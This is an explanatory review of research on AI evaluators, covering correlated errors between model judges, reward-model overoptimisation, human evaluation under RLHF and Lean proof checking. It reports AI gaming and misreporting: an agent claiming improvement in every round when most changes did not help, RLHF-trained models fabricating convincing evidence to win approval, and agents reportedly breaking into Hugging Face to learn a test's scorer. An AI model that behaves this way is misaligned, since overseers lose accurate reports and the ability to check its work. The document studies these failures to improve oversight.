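An evaluator that reads only what the generator wrote may lack the one fact that matters. Park and Choi (July 2026) tested whether a better judge can make up for this. They had an AI agent edit the sign-up pages of a web application to increase sign-ups. In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator either kept it or rolled it back.

One experiment compared three evaluators, running each three times. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model, told to be critical, that read the complete files, the change and its own earlier verdicts. The third kept a change only if measured sign-ups had risen. Sign-ups averaged 33.3 at the start.

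| Evaluator | Accepted, of changes that did not raise sign-ups | Accepted, of changes that did | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds across the runs, but 56% of its changes did not raise sign-ups. In one run, three good changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, then adding testimonials and similar decoration reduced them by 13. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report accepted all six changes.

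The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each row is based on 18 rounds, and the stronger model accepted nine changes, four of which did harm. The 0% and 100% in the bottom row follow necessarily from that evaluator's rule. The sign-ups were simulated, and four properties of the page (whether it had a clear button, its size, the number of steps and the length of the text) determined the result. The stronger model could work out those properties from the files but could not learn how much each one counted. Park and Choi defend the design by pointing to experiments on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to help.

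They also changed their main measure. Their preregistered draft counted accepted changes that had exactly no effect, and all three evaluators score zero on that measure. The published measure also includes changes that did harm, which is more sensible. They disclose the switch, but it means they did not fix the test in advance.

Their control experiment is more persuasive. They gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check from the page itself, such as an email field and text of 40 to 80 words. On this task, the same strong model accepted no unproductive changes, while half the changes accepted on the agent's own report were still unproductive. The strong model seems to have failed on sign-ups because it lacked information rather than because it read carelessly, though this evidence also comes from three short runs with one agent model.

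The paper's only example of an evaluator that reads databases and logs is in a field report, which Park and Choi offer as motivation. A consumer web service let an agent run for about six weeks and judge its own cycles of work. The agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The operators then added an evaluator that read the service's records directly, and in the next few cycles the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. There was no comparison group, and releasing changes does not necessarily bring in users.

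An evaluator with access to the facts can still measure the wrong ones. In one round of the experiment, the agent removed the step where new users confirm their email address. Simulated sign-ups rose by seven, so an evaluator that counted sign-ups would have kept the change. The stronger model rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts, and the owner of a real service might well have rejected it too.

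### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and 1% of faults get past both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

Each checker has the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. A developer has to test both checkers on the same faults and count the faults they both miss.

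More checkers may not help if they all miss the same faults. Of 1,000 faults, there might be 60 that no current model can detect, while each checker also misses 40 others that the rest catch. Ten checkers would then leave the same 60 undetected as two. If each checker still missed 100 faults but their errors were independent, three checkers would leave an average of one undetected.

The same arithmetic applies to a generator that errs on a tenth of its tasks. In the earlier example, where the errors were independent, one output in a hundred was wrong and accepted. If the evaluator misses 60% of this particular generator's errors, six in a hundred are, even if it catches 90% of the errors that other models make. (Several pieces of evidence for one research conclusion can overlap in the same way.)

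### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

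Unlike the 60% in the example above, this 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first is. An evaluator that solves the question itself and compares answers, as the verifiers studied by Zhou and colleagues tended to do, accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it fails half the questions that the generator failed, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the generator's errors.

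Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judging by marking other models' answers against those of a single judge model. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were mistaken. This underrating matters for scalable oversight because the judge is often weaker than the model it evaluates.

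Buying the evaluator from another company may help less than expected. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more on HELM and about 7 points more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than company. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement. Models from different companies may also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

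Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more directly at how similarity affects judging. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right: if each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

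Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than that, and higher scores mean they make more of the same mistakes.

In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge tends to resemble good models. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen scored 41%. Excluding a model from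 judging its own work therefore does not remove all of the bias.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second model will help less as a checker as models improve, and it will help least with errors that people are also unlikely to notice.

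Both studies show correlations in multiple-choice answers, and neither includes any model from the past year and a half. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the overlap, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same option, which could be due to a shared misconception or a wrong key. Faulty keys may also be a problem in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

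More recent models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, found that when several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave the weakest models as much influence as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the group knew nearly all the answers, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time.

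### What a different model adds

A different model can be a better judge than the generator, even when their errors overlap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from other models in the same family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker from another family. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models produced more similar solutions.

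*LLMs as a Jury* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several candidate solutions to each problem, and choosing among them by the consensus of models from other families worked better on all seven benchmarks than letting DeepSeek-V3.2 choose. This is compatible with the Colombian result, because a panel can judge better than the generator and still do worse than its own best member. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from using different models, because it compared the consensus of several models with the judgment of one.

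In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to hold the number of reviews constant. Song had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models also review the same 30 pieces of work by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small Google model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

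The reviewers found partly different errors. Pairs of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, and pairs by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%, which shows some independence but not a great deal. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and its records of the Claude reviews do not include the model's raw output.

A checker may need to be more capable than the generator, or it may only need to be different. Gorbett and Jana studied this question in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (March 2026), using seven small open models. One model answered a question, and a second model read the question and the answer. The researchers then calculated how improbable each word of the answer was according to the second model. They call this value surprise, and a high value suggested an error. They scored the method by how often it gave a wrong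 answer a higher value than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the method averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It helps most when the first model is confidently wrong, since that model then shows no uncertainty. The size of the second model's accuracy advantage made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different peer is enough for this kind of question. However, models of similar size sometimes differed in ability. In the pair they highlight, which scored 0.90, the second model answered 72% of the questions correctly and the first answered 56%.

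The result did not carry over to their other benchmarks. On trivia questions, a more accurate checker helped significantly, presumably because catching an error requires the fact that the generator got wrong. On school arithmetic, the method scored only 0.62, with no clear trend, even though one of the main checkers could solve 90% of the problems itself. Having the second model solve each problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90 but took more computation.

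In every pair in the study, the checker was at least as accurate as the generator. Scalable oversight also has to work when the checker is weaker, which the study didn't test. The closest case was a trivia test in which the checker, a Qwen model, was one percentage point more accurate than the generator, a Mistral model. There the method scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

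## What selecting the best-scored output does to quality

An evaluator that judges ordinary outputs well can still fail when a developer uses it to pick one output from thousands. The third premise in the case for separated evaluation is that a better verdict still means better work, however strongly the developer selects for it. If the evaluator only accepts or rejects outputs, its error rates limit how much selection can improve quality. If it gives scores, the result depends on what kind of errors it makes and whether the generator adapts to them.

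### Sampling until something passes

On any single task, a sample that passes the tests is equally likely to be correct whether it is the first one tried or the thousandth. Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that a weak model can therefore gain little from repeated sampling. They had models solve two sets of small programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and used each problem's original tests as the verifier. A program counted as correct only if it also passed a much longer set of tests. For a problem that asks for the positive numbers in a list, one model's program also truncated every number to an integer. The program still passed the original tests because their lists contained only integers.

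Stroebl and colleagues found that the weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss a larger share of a strong model's errors. Both findings can hold because a weak model writes far more wrong programs, so a larger share of its accepted programs can be wrong even when the verifier catches a larger share of its errors.

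Over a batch of tasks, precision falls as the attempts continue, even though it stays constant on each task. Easy tasks mostly pass at the first attempt, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common. The table below shows this with values that Stroebl and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They estimated that 58% of tasks are easy, and that the model solves these 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

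| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Wrong share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| Second | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| Third | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| All later ones | 11.7% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 62% |

A developer who stops after one attempt gets correct programs for 56% of the tasks, wrong ones for 11% and nothing for the rest. Unlimited attempts give 72% correct and 28% wrong. Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt makes things worse on average. If it does twice as much harm, the second attempt also makes things worse.

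Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they put no penalty on computation. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and they could not explain why. These were small problems and the models are now old, but the mechanism requires only a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work and tasks of unequal difficulty. A task that has failed several times is probably hard, so it may be better to give it to a person than to keep sampling.

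Studies of repeated sampling can hide this problem in how they count success. Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that many count a question as solved if any of, say, 100 answers is correct, although a user receives only one.

### Choosing the highest score

A score lets the developer rank outputs as well as accept or reject them, so extra samples can keep improving the result. The simplest model assumes that quality and score both follow a normal distribution across outputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

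expected quality of the best-scored output = r × expected maximum of N standard normal numbers.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a short proof that writes quality as r times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Picking the output with the highest score makes the first term large, but the remainder still averages zero because it is independent of the score.

For an evaluator with r = 0.5, the formula gives these values in standard deviations above the average output:

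| Number of outputs (N) | Score of the chosen output | Quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Selection still helps here, even with a mediocre evaluator and a thousand candidates, but the score overstates quality by more as the number of candidates grows. Taken at face value, a score of 3.24 implies quality that about one output in 1,700 would match. The selected output's expected quality is only 1.62, which about one in 19 would match. Researchers who report only the best of many results overstate their findings in the same way. A developer who knew r could correct for this by multiplying the score by r.

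A weak evaluator also needs many more candidates. With r = 0.5, it needs about 31 to match a perfect evaluator choosing from 4, and nearly 3,000 to match one choosing from 16. When the perfect evaluator chooses from a large number of candidates, N, the number the weak one needs approaches N^(1/r²), or N⁴ here, but this formula greatly overestimates the number needed at ordinary sample sizes.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also tested the formula where its assumptions don't hold. The researchers generated short programs in a toy language and ran each one to measure its quality, defined as the share of test cases it got right. A learned evaluator scored the programs without running them, using surface features such as which instructions they contained. Its scores correlated with quality at about 0.5. But when it chose from 4,096 programs, its choices reached only about 32% of the quality of a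 perfect evaluator's choices. Random choices would have achieved some of that 32%.

The opposite happened with language models judging real code. The correlation was only about 0.12, but the judge's choices from 32 candidates reached 74% of the best possible quality. That figure may overstate the judge's skill, because a random choice would again have reached part of it. Still, the correlation mostly reflects how well an evaluator separates ordinary outputs, while selection depends on how well it ranks those at the top. A developer who plans to select from a thousand outputs would learn more by checking the quality of the outputs the evaluator scores highest than by measuring the correlation on a random sample.

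### When quality falls

In the normal model, choosing the best-scored output from a larger set never lowers quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that this is also approximately true if the evaluator's errors are independent of quality and confined to a narrow range. Quality can fall only if the evaluator makes some other kind of error.

The evaluator's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose an evaluator scores every output perfectly, except that one in a thousand triggers a fault and gets a score of 6 whatever its quality. Almost no other output scores that high. If several outputs trigger the fault, the developer picks one of them at random. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.98, much higher than for the evaluator in the previous table.

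| Number of outputs (N) | Quality chosen with normal errors, r = 0.5 | Quality chosen with the rare fault, r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 100 outputs, the chance that any of them triggers the fault is only 10%, and the evaluator is excellent. With 1,000, the chance is 63%. With 10,000, at least one output almost certainly triggers the fault, so the developer ends up with an output of average quality. Testing the evaluator on 200 random outputs would probably miss the problem, because 82% of such samples contain no output that triggers the fault.

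Quality can also fall because the outputs change. Gao and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that learned from answers in which the longer ones were always better. It gives longer answers higher scores, which works until the answers become longer than any it has seen. Best-of-N sampling can only pick from what the generator already produces, but training changes the generator, so outputs that trigger a fault in the evaluator can go from one sample in a thousand to the normal output.

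*Proof-Carrying Cognition* found that using a learned evaluator to select from more candidates sometimes lowered quality. In a toy language with six instructions, running the programs and choosing the best raised quality from 8% to 83% of test cases as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. When a learned evaluator chose instead, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and was down to 10% at 2,048. In a richer language, quality levelled off at about 19% with a similar evaluator, while with a stronger one it was still rising at 4,096 candidates, where it reached 36%. Training a model by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned evaluator raised the model's scores, but the reward it earned when its work was run fell by 90%.

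The researchers also looked for large scoring errors on the real code. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the 32 samples included a program that the weaker judge scored at 0.8 or higher but that passed at most a fifth of the tests. Nobody had asked the generator to mislead the judge. The researchers attribute the deception to selection, but they found these programs by comparing the judge's scores with the test results. Their finding shows that ordinary samples can include badly overrated programs, but it doesn't show that the judge would have ranked those programs first.

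### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a developer can optimise against a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It judged which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept back a tenth of these judgements for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

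The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d(α − β log d).

The variable d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 samples and 3.2 for 60,000. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the loss from overoptimisation, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the result for 60,000 well.

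Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more reliable. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than guessing. The size of the generator made less difference. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with nearly the same difference between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly encouraging for scalable oversight, since it suggests that a better generator does not automatically exploit the evaluator more.

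However, Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, both too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, and warned that their curves might break down for models that could. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that August that they had done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

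The experiment also cannot show what happens when the people supplying the comparisons are wrong, because the gold model is correct by definition.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. The problem therefore persists without a separate evaluator, because the model can still exploit whatever the preference data leaves unspecified.

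Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The reason for the first limit is fairly intuitive. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. If the qualities of outputs are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any others, so no method of selection can do better than finding the best of those 2M. The second limit applies because a small divergence does not let the developer move far from the original outputs.

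More data therefore helps very little. If log M is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. The law also implies that K should grow in step with log M. Since K is close to log N for best-of-N sampling, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can choose from roughly ten times as many samples.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and still explained about 95% when random errors changed about a third of the comparison labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of M fitted about as well as its square root. Like Gao and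 colleagues, they used a model instead of people as the gold standard, and they did not train the generator.

They also located each peak using the gold scores. A developer with no measure of true quality sees only the proxy score and cannot tell from it that quality has started to fall.

### Selecting more cautiously

The simplest precaution is to limit how far the outputs can move from those of the original model, either by drawing fewer samples or by adding a penalty for KL divergence during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. It did not improve quality at any given divergence, though they thought this might depend on the training settings. Such a limit prevents a fall in quality only if the developer sets it at roughly the right level.

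Another approach, pessimistic selection, subtracts the evaluator's likely error from each score before comparing them. If the evaluator scores one answer at 9 with a likely error of 3, and another at 8 with a likely error of 0.5, the developer compares 6 with 7.5 and chooses the second. This should help against the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, because the outputs with the most inflated scores are often unlike anything in the evaluator's training data.

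Aouad and colleagues say that pessimistic adjustments can reduce the damage from overoptimisation, citing among others a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues on choosing among sampled answers. They also describe a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that training on pessimistic estimates can succeed where training on an evaluator's plain estimates fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. If the data contain few good answers of some unusual kind, the pessimistic rule will favour familiar and possibly mediocre answers over them.

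Pessimism also requires the evaluator to be uncertain about the outputs it misjudges. In the example of the rare fault, it would help only if the evaluator were unsure about the outputs that trigger the fault, rather than confidently wrong. A developer can estimate uncertainty from how much several evaluators disagree, but the estimate will be too low if they share the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that combining several reward models in this way reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

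A third approach is to measure the true quality of the selected outputs and retrain the evaluator on the results. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the researchers ran the programs that the evaluator had ranked highest and added the outcomes to its training data. In the richer toy language, 300 of these results improved the evaluator more than 3,000 results from random programs, presumably because the evaluator's errors matter most among the top-ranked programs. The method still worked when a search procedure looked for overrated programs, even when the search moved to a new area after every retraining. In the reinforcement learning experiment, refitting the evaluator on real outcomes for a tenth of the work made the true reward six times as high as with a fixed evaluator.

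The advantage over random checking disappeared on real code, where the evaluator was so weak that even the outputs it scored highest were uninformative. The method also needs a way to establish true quality, at least for a sample of the work. Running the program does this for the toy language, but nothing comparable exists for a research proposal or policy advice.

### When people are the evaluator

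Human approval is also a score that a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained for human approval. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

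The rewards used in training imitated human judgement, because having people rate every output would have cost too much. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements on the same task and the other on the preferences of users of a public website that compares chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

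Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the share of all their judgements that were wrong and the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Judgements wrong, before | Judgements wrong, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
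|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more likely to be correct, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people's judgments of the trained model's answers were less accurate than a coin toss. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. People did not become less careful either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

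The judges' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Judges who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

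Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models improved at the tasks while their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The absolute rates are less informative about today's systems, because the models were small and the judges were short of time; a reviewer with several hours and a debugger would catch more errors.

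The trained models' errors were also hard for software to detect. A probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the models in this study. This is another sign that methods that catch planted flaws may not catch flaws that arise in ordinary training.

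*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tried to mislead model judges by instruction instead of training. It asked a model to write subtly wrong code that a judge would approve, whereas Wen and colleagues had not told their models to mislead anyone. Most of the code the model wrote was correct. When it was shown the judge's score after each of four revisions, both the score and the quality of the code went down.

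## Tests and formal proofs as judges

In mathematics, a formal proof checker almost never accepts a faulty argument, however many it is given. Selecting hard for arguments that pass therefore does little damage, and the case for separated evaluation then depends on premise 4, that the evaluator checks what the user wants. Any difference between what it checks and what the user wants is a specification gap. Software tests also leave such gaps, and they cover only a small part of what a program does.

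### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, one with unambiguous meaning that a computer can process. Much of the recent work combining proof assistants with AI uses Lean. The user supplies definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program inside it, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results under a fixed set of rules.

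A simple example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, a number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. Given a = r + r and b = s + s, the proof has to supply a k for which a + b = k + k. If it supplies r + s, the kernel confirms the equation from the rules of addition and accepts the proof. If it supplies r + s + 1, the equation fails and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same check whether the k came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

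In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician gives a similar example, in which a stranger in the Indian city of Erode sends a letter containing what may be a brilliant proof or nonsense. The mathematician would need hours to check every line of a proof written in ordinary prose, but a proof assistant can check the logic if the proof is written in a suitable formal syntax.

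In the precision formula, the kernel's false positive rate is close to zero, so precision is close to one even when only one attempt in a million is correct. The remaining risks are mostly a bug in the kernel and two shortcuts that the language allows. A user can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what needed proving. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual standard for success, which permits neither shortcut, and a program can enforce it. On Lean's public leaderboard, a program verifies the solutions, while every new problem statement goes through careful review.

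However, many correct proofs never reach the kernel because translating them takes so much work. An OpenAI model settled a question about distances between points in the plane with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

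A careful formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would be:

for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that p is prime, q is prime and p + q = n.

Someone in a hurry might instead write:

for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n.

The second version can be proved in one line by choosing p = q = 1. Since 1 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the proof has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Only somebody who knows what the conjecture means can notice the mistake.

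Real mistakes of this kind are subtler, and experts make them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal statements, without proofs, of the main theorems in 50 recent papers from that leading journal. People experienced in Lean then reviewed every statement in depth for missing conditions and mishandled special cases. Finally, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors, and people examined what the models reported.

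The models found no significant problem in 32 of the 50. In 11, they found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. In the other 7, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption. In one of these theorems, the upper limit on a probability includes a factor of log ℓ. When ℓ is 1, that factor is 0, so the theorem would require a positive probability to be no larger than zero. ℓ was plainly meant to be at least 2, and any expert reader would assume so, but in Lean the condition has to be stated.

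An error rate of 22% after expert review is high, and these were mostly the easier cases. Browning and colleagues graded 207 papers by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean. They formalised 36 of the 40 easiest, 3 of the 56 in the middle grade and none of the 74 in the two hardest grades. Lean's main library of mathematics lacks definitions needed for whole areas, such as Riemannian geometry. Each new definition is another place where the formal meaning can differ from the intended one.

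On the other hand, the models caught errors that people had missed, and nobody has reported another error since the team released the corrected statements. By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. An accepted proof rules out the possibility that a statement is accidentally false, but the statement could still be accidentally too weak, like the second version of Goldbach's conjecture.

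### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by one of its models. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the document was 249 pages long and that every result came with a formal proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

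The next large release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. Mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the share as about 42%, which is consistent with Lee's figure if each manuscript has one main result.

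OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. A company representative told Retraction Watch that it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

A Lean file in the repository does not always cover a manuscript's headline result. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts, choosing the most prominent problems. Half were labelled as having a formal proof of the headline result, though Xie had inspected two of those formalisations only in part. In five other groups, the formal proof covered only a companion result. The manuscripts on the Mahler conjectures claim both a symmetric and a general case, but Xie lists a formal proof only for the symmetric one. The claims without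 a formal proof included a result on the Hodge conjecture and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. Xie did not run any of the Lean code, and the repository's catalogue marked the formalisations as unreviewed.

Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also corrected proofs, statements, assumptions and citations in 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

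These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this counts only the errors found in the first day and is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a formal proof.

He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The number of failures matters for the unformalised results because each failure is a chance for a wrong proof to pass OpenAI's checks. If the model had written convincing but wrong proofs for 3,000 problems, and the checks had missed 2% of them, OpenAI would have published 60 wrong results.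 The number of failures would not matter for a result with a formal proof of the intended statement.

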